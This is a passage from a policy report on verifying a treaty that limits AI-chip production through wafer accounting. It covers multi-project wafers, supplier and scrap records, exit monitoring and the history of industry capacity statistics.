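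A destruction rule cannot cover prototypes that customers need to test in their own laboratories. The treaty could instead require customers to return the dies or account for any they destroyed in testing. Even a small delivery of AI processors could exceed the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents. If a customer received 100 H100-sized prototypes and 60 worked, it would have nearly four times that limit. These dies should therefore enter the chip register on delivery, even if the customer plans to return them.

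A reasonable compromise would be to count and label every wafer in fabs that can make AI chips, require destruction or return only for large dies, and exempt only lines that cannot make such chips.

### Several designs on one wafer

A multi-project wafer carries designs from several customers, who share the cost of making it. Much of that cost comes from the masks, the plates that hold the pattern for each layer. Northwest AI Hub (2026), a US chip-research programme, puts a full mask set for TSMC's 28-nanometre process at more than $1.1 million. A customer who needs only a few dozen chips for testing would rather pay for part of a set.

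Foundries run these shared runs, or shuttles, on a timetable. TSMC's *CyberShuttle* programme launches up to ten a month, while TSMC (2000) announced 50 for that year. The programme covers processes from 0.5 micrometres down to 2 nanometres, and TSMC says it can cut prototyping costs by as much as 90%. Since 1998 it has delivered hundreds of multi-project wafers with thousands of devices, which suggests roughly ten designs per wafer, though these totals are too vague to give a reliable average.

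A customer reserves space on a run, then submits its layout by a deadline. The foundry combines the layouts into one mask set, processes the wafers and normally sends each customer only its own dies. Europractice (2025), a service that arranges access to TSMC's shared runs, lists dates for the April 2026 run of one 130-nanometre process that start on 23 December and end with an estimated shipment on 18 June. Orders of 200 dies or more may take one to three weeks longer. One reservation can include several different chips, so inspectors could not determine the number of designs on a wafer from a list of customers.

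Each customer usually receives few dies. GlobalFoundries' *GlobalShuttle multi-project wafer program* includes up to 100 dies in its basic fee. USJC, a Japanese foundry, delivers 60 dies per wafer for a 4.07 by 4.07 mm plot on its 55-nanometre process. Those 60 dies cover about 1.4% of the wafer.

USJC's figure makes sense if each design appears once in every lithography exposure. At the maximum size of 26 by 33 mm, the formula used earlier for dies gives 59 complete exposures on a 300 mm wafer. Each exposure has room for 48 plots of USJC's size, ignoring the lanes where the saw cuts. But it could also hold one H100-sized die, with 44 square millimetres left for a token second design. An account that recorded only "one multi-project wafer" could not distinguish these cases:

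| | Wafer with 48 small designs | Wafer with one AI processor and a token design |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers in the account | 1 | 1 |
| Area of the largest die, in square millimetres | 17 | 814 |
| Dies of that design on the wafer | 59 | 59 |
| Share of each exposure | 2% | 95% |

Counting dies does not help either, because both kinds of wafer carry 59 dies of the largest design. If 60% of those dies worked, fewer than 300 wafers of the second kind would supply 10,000 AI processors.

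The account therefore needs the area of each design and the number of copies in each exposure. From these, inspectors can calculate how much of the run a design uses:

wafer equivalents = wafers × copies per exposure × die area / exposure area

If a run of 20 wafers includes one 400-square-millimetre processor in each 858-square-millimetre exposure, that processor uses 20 × 400/858, or about 9.3, wafer equivalents. The wafer equivalents for all the designs, cutting lanes, test patterns and empty space should add up to 20. If the declared designs and lanes fill only 600 of the 858 square millimetres, inspectors should ask what is in the other 258. They could check the declaration against an image of a finished wafer, and the image would also reveal any die larger than declared.

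Shared wafers are sometimes used for production as well as prototypes. Baas's *Multi-Project Wafer (MPW) Organizations* describes two services, MOSIS and CMP, that offer both prototyping and small-volume production. MOSIS has made more than 50,000 designs since 1981. A treaty that exempted multi-project wafers as prototypes would also exempt some ordinary production.

Finally, the account has to include dies that nobody ordered. Suppose a foundry runs 12 wafers with 59 copies of each design and sends each customer 100 dies. That leaves 608 dies of each design. If one design is an AI processor with a 60% yield, about 365 of its leftover dies work, more than 20 times the draft treaty's limit of 16. The foundry should have to destroy them or keep them in the account. When a customer buys whole wafers, as Northwest AI Hub's programme allows, the delivery record should list every design on them,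 because the buyer may be receiving chips that belong to somebody else.

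## Can the declared inputs, scrap and shipments be confirmed outside the fab's own books?

An operator who leaves wafers out of every internal record still has to obtain blank silicon and get the finished wafers packaged. Other companies usually supply the silicon and do the packaging, and they keep their own records. Scrap may never go to another company, so inspectors would have to physically examine the scrapped wafers.

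### Who supplies the blanks

Five companies dominate the supply of blank wafers. Silverado's *China's Underestimated Semiconductor Silicon Wafer Industry* (2026), from an American policy group, puts their 2024 market shares across all wafer sizes at 29% for Shin-Etsu and 19% for SUMCO (both Japanese), 14% for GlobalWafers (Taiwan), 12% for SK Siltron (South Korea) and 11% for Siltronic (Germany). In 2021, five non-Chinese firms made 98% of the world's 300 mm wafers.

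That share has probably fallen, because Chinese makers grew from 3% of the world's wafer capacity in 2020 to 28% in 2025. One of them, ESWIN, will reach 1.2 million wafers a month in 2026, nearly twice its capacity in 2024. Silverado also cites a forecast that plants in China would meet 45% of the country's demand for 300 mm wafers in 2025, up from 25% in 2022. It reports that the government has urged chip makers to buy locally.

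If a fab in Taiwan buys wafers from a Japanese supplier, a false receipt has to match the records of a foreign company that has no obvious reason to help. A Chinese fab and a Chinese supplier answer to the same government, which could tell both to omit the same wafers. Inspectors would then need to audit the wafer maker too, which would reintroduce measurement error because sawing turns part of each silicon crystal into dust.

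### Matching sales to receipts

The shipper/receiver comparison that nuclear inspectors use can be exact for wafers. The supplier sends the inspectors the code of every wafer it ships, with the date and destination, and the fab sends them the code of every wafer it receives. The two lists should be identical, except for wafers still in transit. If the supplier lists 11,000 wafers and the fab lists 10,800, the inspectors can use the codes to identify the 200 missing from the fab's list and ask about them.

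Supply contracts are less useful. Chen (2026), in *Micron's 10-year deal with GlobalWafers signals tighter 12-inch supply*, reports that the memory maker Micron has signed a ten-year agreement with GlobalWafers. An inspector could compare deliveries with such a contract, but Micron may order more than the contract requires or buy from other suppliers.

Matched receipts establish how many blanks entered the fab. To work out how many became product wafers, inspectors have to allow for stock, reclaimed wafers (used ones that a company has stripped and polished), non-product use and breakage. For one quarter in the example fab, with invented figures for everything except the starts, the calculation could look like this:

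| | Wafers | Who else could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock of blanks | 50,000 | Inspectors, by counting |
| New wafers delivered | + 136,000 | Suppliers |
| Reclaimed wafers delivered | + 9,000 | Reclaim companies |
| Closing stock of blanks | − 51,500 | Inspectors, by counting |
| Test and other non-product wafers | − 13,000 | Nobody |
| Broken or returned to the supplier | − 500 | Suppliers, for returns |
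| Product wafers started | 130,000 | |

The weak entry is the 13,000 non-product wafers. An operator who overstated it by 10% could hide 1,300 product starts, or 1% of the quarter's total. Supplying about 10,000 H100s a year would take 260 wafers, or 65 a quarter, and an overstatement of only 0.5% would hide them.

### How tight are the published statistics?

SEMI collects shipment figures from its member wafer makers. The figures cover new test wafers as well as wafers for products, according to SEMI's *Silicon Wafer Shipment Statistics*. SEMI (2026) puts the 2025 total at 12,973 million square inches, or about 118 million wafers if all were 300 mm. In the third quarter of 2026, shipments reached 3,756 million square inches, 13.4% more than a year earlier, according to Evertiq's *Silicon wafer shipments increase 13.4% in Q3 as AI demand broadens* (2026).

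SEMI rounds these figures to the nearest million square inches, or about 9,100 wafers of 300 mm. That is 35 times the 260 wafers that inspectors would want to detect. Even if the example fab hid 1% of its starts, or 5,200 wafers a year, the hidden wafers would total less than one rounding step.

Incomplete coverage causes much larger errors. Silverado notes that SEMI's data come mostly from producers outside China. TechInsights' *Silicon Wafer 300mm Drives Long-Term Growth* (2026) puts wafer revenue in 2025 at $13.4 billion, up 0.7%, whereas SEMI reports $11.4 billion, down 1.2%. Chinese makers could account for the $2 billion gap. Silverado counts $2.7 billion in revenue for nine of them, although some of that may come from other products. TechInsights and SEMI may also define the market differently.

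Customs statistics are no more precise. Silverado reports that China imported 839 tonnes of silicon wafers in the first four months of 2026. A 300 mm wafer weighs about 128 grams, so 260 of them weigh about 33 kg, or 0.004% of those imports.

Published totals could still help inspectors check whether suppliers' reports were complete. If the suppliers that report under a treaty listed sales equivalent to 90 million wafers in a year when SEMI counted 118 million, some supplier or type of wafer would be missing from the reports. Only the wafer codes are precise enough to check an individual fab.

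### Stockpiled and reclaimed blanks

Code matching covers only the wafers a fab buys after the treaty begins, and many chip makers already hold large stocks. After the pandemic, the ratio of memory makers' raw-material stocks, which include wafers, to their sales rose to five times its historical average, according to SEMI's *2025 Silicon Wafer Market* (2025). In *Sumco Soars But Their Downturn Recovery Still Remains Very Much A Work*, Keating (2026) explains that long-term contracts forced customers to accept wafers they didn't need, and that stocks were still mostly at record highs in May 2026. Some of SUMCO's customers were adding to their stocks because they worried about supply, according to Quartr's *Sumco (3436) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026).

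Inspectors could count the declared stocks on their first visit, but they would miss blanks in an undeclared warehouse. The 5,200 blanks needed to hide 1% of the example fab's starts for a year would fill 208 boxes of 25 and fit in a small storeroom. To find such a stockpile, inspectors could compare everything that suppliers sold to the fab over the previous few years with what the fab started, discarded and still held. But they would have to rely on old fab records that nobody had checked at the time.

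Governments may hold some data on past wafer stocks. Yoon's *Days of Inventory* (about 2018) used figures from Japan's economy ministry to estimate how many days of wafer inventory the industry had. An industry-wide figure would not reveal one fab's hoard, but it suggests that a government can collect stock data without much resistance.

Reclaimed wafers, which fabs normally use for testing, create a different difficulty. SEMI's shipment totals leave them out, according to its *Global Silicon Wafer Shipments on Track for 2020 Recovery* (2020). TrendForce's *RS Technologies to Expand Monthly Capacity of Reclaimed Wafers* (2024) reports that a company can reclaim the same wafer about ten times, and that RS Technologies, a large reclaimer, expected world output of 1.74 million reclaimed wafers a month in 2024. If all of these measured 300 mm, their total area for the year would equal 19% of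 the new silicon SEMI counted in 2024.

The mix of new and reclaimed test wafers can also change while production stays the same. In 2013, the volume of reclaimed wafers grew 18% while shipments of new silicon were flat, and several reclaimers told SEMI that customers had found ways to use fewer new test wafers. If a fab replaces 2,000 new test wafers with reclaimed ones and keeps buying the same number of blanks, it has 2,000 spare blanks and its purchases look normal.

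The blank account therefore has to track each wafer to the reclaimer and back. If polishing removes the code, the reclaimer would have to mark the wafer again and record both codes. The reclaim market seems concentrated enough to make this practical, since RS Technologies alone aims for a share of more than 35%. Repeated polishing thins the wafers, but a treaty shouldn't assume that reclaimed wafers are harmless, because a government that tolerated poor yields might try to make chips on the better ones.

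### Good wafers recorded as scrap

Staff may have to scrap a wafer because of breakage, a processing error or contamination. They can rarely rework a wafer once a machine has etched a misaligned pattern into the film beneath the light-sensitive coating.

Chip makers rarely publish current scrap rates, which would reveal how well their processes work. A loss of a few per cent is plausible for a mature fab, and a new process can lose far more. The example fab's 2% loss over a route of 1,000 steps means losing about one wafer in 50,000 at each step. If that rose to one in 40,000, the fab would scrap about 2,500 more wafers a year. An inspector could not easily tell whether such a small reported increase was real.

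An operator could process a declared wafer normally, record it as a failure at the final electrical test, and send it to a secret packaging plant. The scrap entry reduces the expected work in progress by one wafer, and the wafer has left the line, so the accounts balance. The supplier's records also match, because the fab declared the blank when it arrived. The operator needs no hidden start or extra silicon, and inspectors who counted the wafers on the line would find only declared ones.

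To hide 260 wafers as scrap, the operator would add 2.5% to the example fab's 10,400 scrapped wafers a year, which raises the scrap rate from 2% to 2.05%. If wafers failed independently, the yearly total would typically vary by √10,400, or about 102, and an extra 260 would look suspicious. But one wrong recipe can ruin a whole lot. If all scrap came in lots of 25, there would be 416 such events a year, and the total would typically vary by 25 × √416, or about 510 wafers, so the false entries would fall within the normal variation. Real fabs probably fall between these two cases.

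Wafers honestly declared as scrap can still contain working chips. A company might discard an H100 wafer on which only 20% of the dies worked, but that wafer would supply 12 working H100s.

### Destroying, storing or weighing scrap

The most reliable way to confirm scrap is for inspectors to watch the wafers being destroyed. The example fab would put its scrapped wafers, about 200 a week, in a sealed box. Inspectors would read each wafer's code, compare it with the scrap entry, check that the wafer had roughly the right number of layers for its last recorded step, and watch it go through a crusher. The layer check is necessary because the operator could copy a good wafer's code onto a worn-out test wafer and destroy that instead. When a wafer has shattered inside a machine, inspectors could check whether the fragments add up to about 128 grams, the weight of a whole wafer.

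Failed wafers that engineers want to study could go into sealed storage instead. A year's scrap from the example fab would fill 416 boxes, so space is not an obstacle. But some of the stored wafers may be usable, so inspectors would have to keep checking the seals. A government that left the treaty could also take the whole store.

With measured discard, the operator would destroy the wafers alone and report the quantity, which would take less work than witnessed destruction. This works tolerably well for nuclear waste because instruments can detect the plutonium or uranium in it. A scale would show that a fab had discarded 25.5 kg of silicon, the weight of 200 wafers, but the fragments could come from cheap blanks. A microscope might show what kind of chip the fragments came from, but would be unlikely to show which wafers. For large dies, witnessed destruction seems worth the extra work.

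Worn-out test wafers should go through the same crusher, unless they go to a reclaimer. Every wafer whose code a supplier had reported would then have to end up at the crusher, a reclaimer or a packaging plant, or still be in the fab. This would also expose an operator who overstated how many test wafers the fab used. If the fab claimed 13,000 in a quarter but used only 11,700, it would eventually have 1,300 too few to crush or send to a reclaimer.

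### From the fab to the packaging plant

The fab ships finished wafers to a test or packaging firm, which would report the code of every wafer that arrived. Inspectors would compare that list with the fab's closing transactions. As with blanks, the check is strongest when the two companies are independent. TSMC packages many AI chips itself, so inspectors would have to read the codes on those wafers themselves when they arrive.

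After the wafers are cut up, the firm counts dies, and totals become less informative. If the example fab made only H100s, its 9,800 finished wafers a week would contain about 617,000 dies, of which 370,000 would work at a 60% yield. Leaving another 1% of wafers out of the books would add 3,700 working dies. If the packaging plant reported those dies while the extra wafers stayed undeclared, the yield would appear to rise from 60% to 60.6%, a change too small to raise suspicion.

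The identifier stored in each die's fuses can link a chip back to its wafer. Suppose an inspector reads a chip in a data centre and finds that it came from lot A417, wafer 12, fifth column, third row. The wafer account should list that wafer, and the packaging firm should have received it. If the account doesn't list it, the inspector has evidence of an undeclared wafer, which may have supplied dozens of other chips. If two chips have the same identifier, at least one of the identifiers is false.

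Changing an identifier afterwards is difficult because, as nacicankaya explains, the fuses that store it can be blown but not restored. A cheat could corrupt the number by blowing more fuses, but to change it to a value of their choice, they would have to open the package and rebuild part of the circuit with a focused ion beam. nacicankaya also describes a proposal by Zhang and Guin (2019) in which each company cryptographically signs the identifier when it hands the chip on, which creates a record of custody from the fab to the final user.

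These protections don't help if the operator burns in a false identifier at the start. An H100 wafer with 63 dies and a 60% yield has about 25 failed dies, whose identifiers are unused. The operator could give those identifiers to working dies from a hidden wafer. Each identifier would then be unique and point to a declared wafer. Inspectors would need their own copy of the declared wafer's test results, obtained before the chips left, to see that the dies in those positions had failed. Having an independent firm test the wafers and burn in the identifiers would be better still.

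High-bandwidth memory offers another check on the packaging plant, because it often comes from a company in another country. At five stacks per H100, a plant that received 5,000 stacks and used them only for H100s should have made no more than 1,000 processors. If it used all the stacks but reported only 900 processors, it would have to show inspectors the 500 spoiled stacks.

All of these checks work only if the wafer goes to a declared plant or somebody later finds the chip. If an undeclared wafer goes to an undeclared packaging plant, neither the fab nor the plant reports it.

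### Watching the exits

Arms inspectors have dealt with a similar problem by watching what left a factory. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. A Soviet plant at Votkinsk had assembled one of the banned missiles, the SS-20. It continued to assemble the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile whose first stage looked much the same from the outside. American inspectors therefore lived beside the plant and monitored its exits around the clock for 13 years. Soviet inspectors did the same at a rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah.

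The inspectors could measure vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, X-ray missile canisters and open a few canisters each year. Smaller vehicles could leave unsearched. Baker finds no known major failure in the verification systems of the INF Treaty and two later treaties on long-range missiles, START and New START. Those systems also used satellites and other inspections, so their record does not show how well the portals would have worked alone.

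A size limit would exempt almost nothing leaving a fab from inspection. A missile stage is several metres long, whereas a FOUP is less than half a metre wide, and stolen wafers don't need to travel in one. The 260 wafers for 10,000 H100s would make a stack 20 cm high without packing. The working dies cut from them would weigh about 15 kg and fit in a few briefcases. Inspectors would therefore have to search people, bags, waste bins and machine parts going out for repair, at every exit and on every shift.

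Declared shipments would be easy to confirm. The example fab sends out about 56 boxes of 25 wafers a day. Each wafer weighs 128 grams, so inspectors could check the count by weighing each box, without opening it and exposing the wafers to dust. An airport-style X-ray machine would probably reveal a stack of wafers in a bag. A few dies in a pocket would be much harder to find, and a patient operator could smuggle dies out that way. Five wafers a week yield 190 working H100 dies, which together weigh less than 300 grams. Since fabs normally ship their wafers whole, inspectors should also ask about the purpose of any wafer-cutting saw in the plant.

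A portal could also monitor deliveries. If inspectors read the codes on blank wafers at the receiving dock, they would have their own record of the fab's inputs. This would be especially useful where the fab and its supplier answer to the same government. Small deliveries could still be smuggled in, for the same reason that small shipments could be smuggled out.

### The weakest flow

Scrap is the hardest of the three flows to confirm from outside records. An operator needs a supplier's help or an old stockpile to falsify deliveries, and the packaging plant's help to falsify declared shipments. It can falsify a scrap entry alone, because no other company's books have to match the entry and inspectors expect a scrapped wafer to be missing.

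The scrap count is also the easiest weakness to fix, because inspectors could easily watch 200 wafers being crushed each week. If they did, the hardest remaining task would be to stop wafers from leaving outside the declared shipments, since even a well-run portal could miss objects this small.

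## How well have industry capacity reports worked?

From 1994 until early 2012, chip makers reported their wafer starts every quarter to a programme called Semiconductor International Capacity Statistics (SICAS), which published world totals. It is the closest precedent for the declarations a treaty would require, although its members joined by choice and had no production limit to evade.

### How SICAS pooled the figures

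SICAS (2009) described its methods in a release for the second quarter of 2009. By then, 27 large chip makers were taking part, with support from industry associations in Europe, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the United States. Any chip maker could join, and the results were open to everyone, including companies that reported nothing.

Each member sent its worldwide capacity and actual wafer starts to an independent data collector, with different collectors for different regions. A central collector then combined their figures into a world total. Only the collectors saw individual companies' figures.

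Members counted the wafers in all their own fabs but left out any that another chip maker produced for them, to avoid counting any wafer twice. They reported weekly averages and calculated capacity as if a fab ran 24 hours a day, seven days a week, 52 weeks a year. SICAS converted most of the figures to 8-inch (200 mm) equivalents.

SICAS gave its most detailed breakdown for MOS chips, which include nearly all modern processors and memory. It sorted them into eight categories by line width, from 0.7 micrometres or more down to less than 0.08. It also gave separate totals for foundry wafers and for 300 mm wafers. No category separated processors from memory, so a modern version with the same categories could not show how many AI processors the world makes.

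The release explains how SICAS kept the figures secret but mentions no audit. The totals were probably only as accurate as what the members submitted.

### Why starts mattered more than capacity

Four quarters show how far wafer starts and capacity can diverge. Semiconductor Digest (2006) reported the figures for 2006, and its *SICAS 4Q10 data* (2011) reported those for 2010. For 2009, starts are capacity multiplied by utilization (the share of capacity in use).

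| Quarter | Capacity, wafers per week | Starts, wafers per week | Utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2006 | 1,744,400 | 1,591,200 | 91.2% |
| First quarter of 2009 | 1,995,000 | about 1,133,000 | 56.8% |
| Second quarter of 2009 | 1,920,900 | about 1,494,000 | 77.8% |
| Fourth quarter of 2010 | 2,029,900 | 1,890,200 | 93.1% |

The figures are all for integrated circuits, in 8-inch wafer equivalents. Between the first and second quarters of 2009, wafer starts rose by about a third while capacity shrank by 3.7%. By the second quarter of 2010, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *IC capacity nears 100%* (2010), starts were 64% above their low point but capacity was only 0.6% above its low point, so an inspector who knew only the capacity would have missed nearly the whole recovery.

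No reader of SICAS's totals could have noticed if the example fab hid 1% of its starts. The 100 missing wafers a week would equal 225 in 8-inch equivalents. SICAS rounded its totals to the nearest 100 wafers a week, so the published figure would change by about 200, but world starts rose by about 32,000 a week in the fourth quarter of 2010 alone.

### Why the reports stopped

The Taiwanese foundries TSMC and UMC and the Taiwanese memory maker Nanya left SICAS in 2011. Bill McClean, president of the market-research firm IC Insights, estimated that the programme covered 88% of the world's capacity when publication began in the 1990s, 70% just before the three companies left and 57% afterwards (quoted in EE Times, *SIA pulls plug on fab capacity report*, 2012). More than half of the lost coverage had therefore gone before the three companies left, although their departure was the more visible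 loss.

A TSMC spokeswoman told EE Times that the company regarded detailed capacity figures, such as those for each process generation, as trade secrets. TSMC continued to publish its overall utilization by fab and by quarter. UMC left after TSMC because it would have been the only Taiwanese foundry still in the survey, and the results would have reflected "a data pool of one".

UMC's phrase describes a general weakness of pooled figures. If only two companies report in a category, each can find the other's exact number by subtracting its own from the published total. TSMC and UMC were the two largest foundries, so the foundry total gave each a fair idea of the other's business. McClean suspected that this was why they left, but neither company said so.

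The last SICAS report, for the fourth quarter of 2011, appeared on 29 February 2012 with a notice that gave changes in participation as the reason. SICAS's own executive committee decided to end the reports, according to *SIA committed to data programs, says chief* (2012), an interview with the president of the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the American trade body that distributed them.

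By then the totals had become hard to interpret. In the last report, capacity, including simpler devices such as single transistors, was 2.04 million wafers a week, down from 2.23 million a year earlier. Actual capacity may have barely fallen, since TSMC's capacity alone was larger than the drop. The company gave its 2010 capacity as 11.33 million 8-inch equivalent wafers, or about 218,000 a week.

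Utilization fell over the same year from 92.9% to 86.2%, but the departures explain much less of this drop. If TSMC had been running at 97.7%, the SICAS average for foundries in late 2010, removing it would have lowered the overall figure by only about half a percentage point. A real downturn is a more likely cause. EE Times' *UMC sees utilization falling below 70% in Q4* (2011) reports that UMC expected its utilization to end the year below 70%, after starting it above 90%.

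Design & Reuse's *IC capacity utilization declined in 3Q 2011* (2011) warned that most comparisons with earlier quarters were invalid. To repair the series, it recommended adding the capacity that TSMC and UMC still published in their financial results. This worked only for the overall total, because the published results lacked the breakdown that TSMC wanted to keep confidential.

A similar survey of chip sales, World Semiconductor Trade Statistics (WSTS), lost Intel and AMD at about the same time. Together they made nearly all the world's microprocessors, so a total for microprocessors revealed a great deal about both. WSTS had faced the same problem in 2004 with programmable logic chips, where Xilinx and Altera had more than 90% of the market, and had merged those chips into a larger category. That may not have been enough for Altera, which Semico Research's *Intel Leaves WSTS* lists among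 the companies that did not report, along with Apple, Broadcom and Qualcomm. Semico sells competing data and had an interest in making the survey look dispensable, but its list suggests that coarser categories don't guarantee participation.

### Databases built from estimates

Nearly three years after SICAS closed, Jewell (2014) wrote in *Semiconductor Capacity Utilization Rising* that no reliable global capacity data had existed since. Jewell estimated world utilization at "over 80%" by assuming that it lay between the US rate of close to 70% and the rate for TSMC and UMC of over 100%. Other estimates sound more exact. IC Insights projected 93.0% for 2022 in *Wafer Capacity Forecast to Climb 8.7% As 10 New Fabs Enter Production* (2022), and SIA (2022) put recent quarters at over 95%.

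Commercial databases now list individual fabs, which SICAS never did. The third-quarter 2026 edition of SEMI's *World Fab Watch* covered more than 1,600 fabs, research lines and pilot lines. Analysts for a related SEMI product, *World Fab Forecast*, start from public information and check it through inquiries and occasional company visits. A company that wants to keep a number private can decline to give it.

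The OECD's December 2025 database combines World Fab Watch, two TechInsights databases and research by OECD staff. The three commercial sources date from 2023, 2024 and 2025. The OECD warns that they contain so many estimates that confidence intervals would not be meaningful. A confidence interval describes how far a measurement might be from the true value, and many of these figures are informed guesses rather than measurements. The OECD's agreements with the data sellers prevent it from publishing figures that would reveal a single company's capacity.

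The sources disagree most about process generation, which is also what matters most for AI chips. The OECD compared the generations Samsung's foundry business advertises with those the two data sellers list for it. Samsung names 11 generations, SEMI five and TechInsights eight, and only the 3-nanometre and 28-nanometre processes appear on all three lists. Neither database includes Samsung's 4-nanometre or 7-nanometre process. SEMI also lists a 9-nanometre process for GlobalFoundries, although the smallest on the company's own list is 12 nanometres. A treaty that covered every fab at 10 nanometres or below and relied on SEMI's list would include GlobalFoundries by mistake.

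SEMI usually lists one feature size for each fab, often the smallest it can make, while TechInsights estimates how the fab's capacity divides among several. If a fab can process 40,000 wafers a month but uses its most advanced process for only 10,000, counting all of its capacity under that process would overstate its advanced capacity fourfold.

For China, by contrast, the OECD thinks its capacity estimate is probably too low. Chinese companies have little reason to publish their capacity while other governments complain about overproduction, and the data sellers have sometimes added a Chinese fab's investment only after the press reported it. The OECD puts China's capacity for logic chips below 20 nanometres at 390,000 wafers a month in 8-inch equivalents, or about 173,000 wafers of 300 mm. If the true figure were 10% higher, the estimate would miss about 17,000 of the 300 mm wafers every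 month, while making 10,000 H100s takes 260.

Only 48 fabs in the OECD's database can make logic chips below 20 nanometres, and 96% of those make nothing else. A treaty covering these chips would therefore need declarations from a few dozen specialised plants, and could largely ignore the mixed fabs that complicate the wider statistics. The OECD concludes, however, that commercial datasets on the broader industry are not sufficient to answer key policy questions, and calls for governments to develop better ones together.

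### How a fab can run at more than 100%

Utilization above 100% usually means that someone has divided two figures that aren't comparable, though it can look like proof of undeclared production. According to Semiconductor Digest, TSMC did this publicly in 2001, when it showed investors a chart with utilization above 100% for several quarters. Jewell also found utilization above 100% for TSMC and UMC combined and attributed it to differences in definition and timing.

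Suppose the example fab has a capacity of exactly 10,000 starts a week, or 130,000 a quarter, and uses all of it. After scrap, it finishes 127,400 wafers. Depending on what the fab or an analyst compares, its utilization could be any of these:

| What goes wrong | Wafers counted | Capacity used | Utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: starts divided by maximum starts | 130,000 | 130,000 | 100% |
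| Shipments include 5,000 wafers finished last quarter | 132,400 | 130,000 | 102% |
| Shipments include 6,500 wafers that a partner made | 133,900 | 130,000 | 103% |
| Capacity allows for a week's closure that the fab skipped | 130,000 | 120,000 | 108% |
| Capacity assumes 70 layers per wafer, but the products have 60 | 151,700 | 130,000 | 117% |

The last row assumes that lithography limits the fab's output. At 70 layers, 10,000 wafers a week need 700,000 passes through the lithography machines. The same number of passes would produce 11,667 wafers of a 60-layer product. A fab's capacity in wafers therefore depends on what it is making, and a treaty that recorded one fixed capacity would cause false alarms whenever a fab moved to simpler chips. After such a move, an operator could also hide wafers as long as the reported number stayed below the old limit.

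Official American statistics also use a different definition of capacity from SICAS. FRED's *Capacity Utilization* explains that the US Federal Reserve defines capacity as the most a plant can sustain on a realistic schedule with normal downtime. A fab that stops for maintenance or holidays has a lower capacity under this definition than under SICAS's, which assumed round-the-clock operation, so the same wafer starts give a higher utilization.

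Timing can matter even more than definitions. SICAS reported that foundries used 50% of their capacity in the first quarter of 2009, while Jewell's figure for TSMC and UMC was 35%. SICAS counted wafers when they started, and Jewell counted them when they shipped, about three months later. The low shipments probably reflect the collapse in orders during late 2008, while the starts already include the first orders of the recovery. The SICAS figure also covers other foundries, which may explain part of the gap.

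### What governments collect

Governments can require answers that a trade association can only request. Japan's economy ministry, METI, surveys manufacturers' production under rules based on the national Statistics Act, according to METI's *Indices of Industrial Production (Preliminary Report)* (2012). The survey counts finished devices rather than wafers, but it resembles a material balance because manufacturers report what they produced, received, sold and shipped in other ways.

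METI corrected these figures long after the production they covered. In July 2011, it raised the value of Japan's 2010 production of chips and related devices by 1.2%, from ¥5.99 trillion to ¥6.06 trillion. In January 2012, it lowered the value by 0.3%. For one type of device, the second revision reduced the number produced in January 2010, two years earlier, by 3.6%. Nothing suggests cheating. But if honest companies need corrections of this size, a treaty has to limit how long a fab may revise a declaration and require a reason for each change. Otherwise an operator whose books failed an inspection could explain the discrepancy as a late correction.

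The first revision also shows that a balanced account is weak evidence that its figures are accurate. For another type of device, production plus receipts, minus sales and other shipments, implied that stocks grew by 48.29 million units in January 2010. METI then raised production by 12 million units and other shipments by 19 million, with smaller changes to the rest, and the implied growth became 48.25 million. The original figures were almost as consistent as the corrected ones, so an inspector who checked only consistency would have had no reason to question them.

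The United States has relied on a voluntary request at least once. In September 2021, during the global chip shortage, the Commerce Department asked companies along the supply chain about their production, stocks and orders, and warned that it might compel them to answer if too few replied. TSMC answered but said it had disclosed no customer-specific information.

The United States still publishes regular statistics, but they aren't detailed enough to help an inspector. YCharts' *US Capacity Utilization*, which republishes Federal Reserve data, puts the rate for semiconductors and related equipment at 70.2% in March 2026, down from 77.9% a year earlier. That could mean that American fabs started fewer wafers, or that companies opened new fabs faster than they filled them. The two can't be distinguished from a percentage, which is a good reason for a treaty to require the number of starts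 instead.

### Designing a declaration that companies will keep filing

SICAS gave its members little reason to stay, because a company that left could still read the report. By contrast, companies that take part in SEMI's confidential surveys of equipment and material suppliers receive the resulting report in exchange for their figures. They send the figures to an independent financial firm, which checks them and passes on only summaries. SEMI says each survey draws on more than 80% of its industry. A treaty could offer a stronger incentive by letting equipment makers sell and service machines only for fabs with up-to-date declarations.

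An international inspectorate would find it harder to keep figures confidential. If two or three plants make most AI chips, a published total can't hide what each one produces, and a national total may cover only one fab. The inspectorate would have to receive each fab's figures separately and publish almost nothing. Chip makers trusted outside collectors with such data for years, but those collectors worked for the industry, while an inspectorate would employ people from countries whose own chip makers compete with the companies being inspected.

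A treaty could reduce the risk by asking for less detail. TSMC objected to revealing its capacity for each process generation, but a treaty may only need one total for all the processes that can make AI chips. WSTS did something similar when it merged categories. Inspectors would still need to see the separate figures inside the fab to match lots with the declaration, but they would not have to take them away.

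The declaration should give starts, finished wafers, scrap and work in progress as whole numbers of 300 mm wafers, using the same booking point and closing time for every fab. As in SICAS, the company that runs the fab should report the wafers, whoever ordered them. Utilization could be left out. Inspectors who want it can calculate it from the starts and a capacity figure given with its assumed product mix and working hours.

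The industry's experience helps least with auditing. SICAS mentions no check against fab records, SEMI's financial firm checks submitted figures, and the OECD compares databases with public information. None of them describes routinely counting wafers on a factory floor to test a company's report. Their long use shows that chip makers can compile such numbers every quarter, but without those counts it gives no error rate on which a treaty could base its alarm threshold. Negotiators could measure the error rate by comparing declarations with physical counts at a few volunteer fabs for a year or two before any limit took effect.

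## Where does the comparison with nuclear material break down?

Wafers are separate objects with their own codes, so an honest account of them should balance exactly once staff have corrected any recording mistakes, whereas plutonium measurements at a reprocessing plant have a 1% error. Inspectors at both kinds of plant are looking for a very small share of production. If wafer counts had the same 1% error, the example fab's yearly starts would be uncertain by 5,200 wafers, and inspectors could not hope to notice the 260 needed for 10,000 H100s.

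A treaty would also require figures that the operator already uses to run the plant. An operator that falsified the original records would have more trouble tracing its own production faults.

### The same blank can become different chips

Plutonium is itself dangerous, so a missing kilogram matters however its container is labelled. The importance of a blank wafer depends on the pattern the fab puts on it. The same blank could become 38 working H100s or, at the same defect density, about 600 phone processors of 100 square millimetres each.

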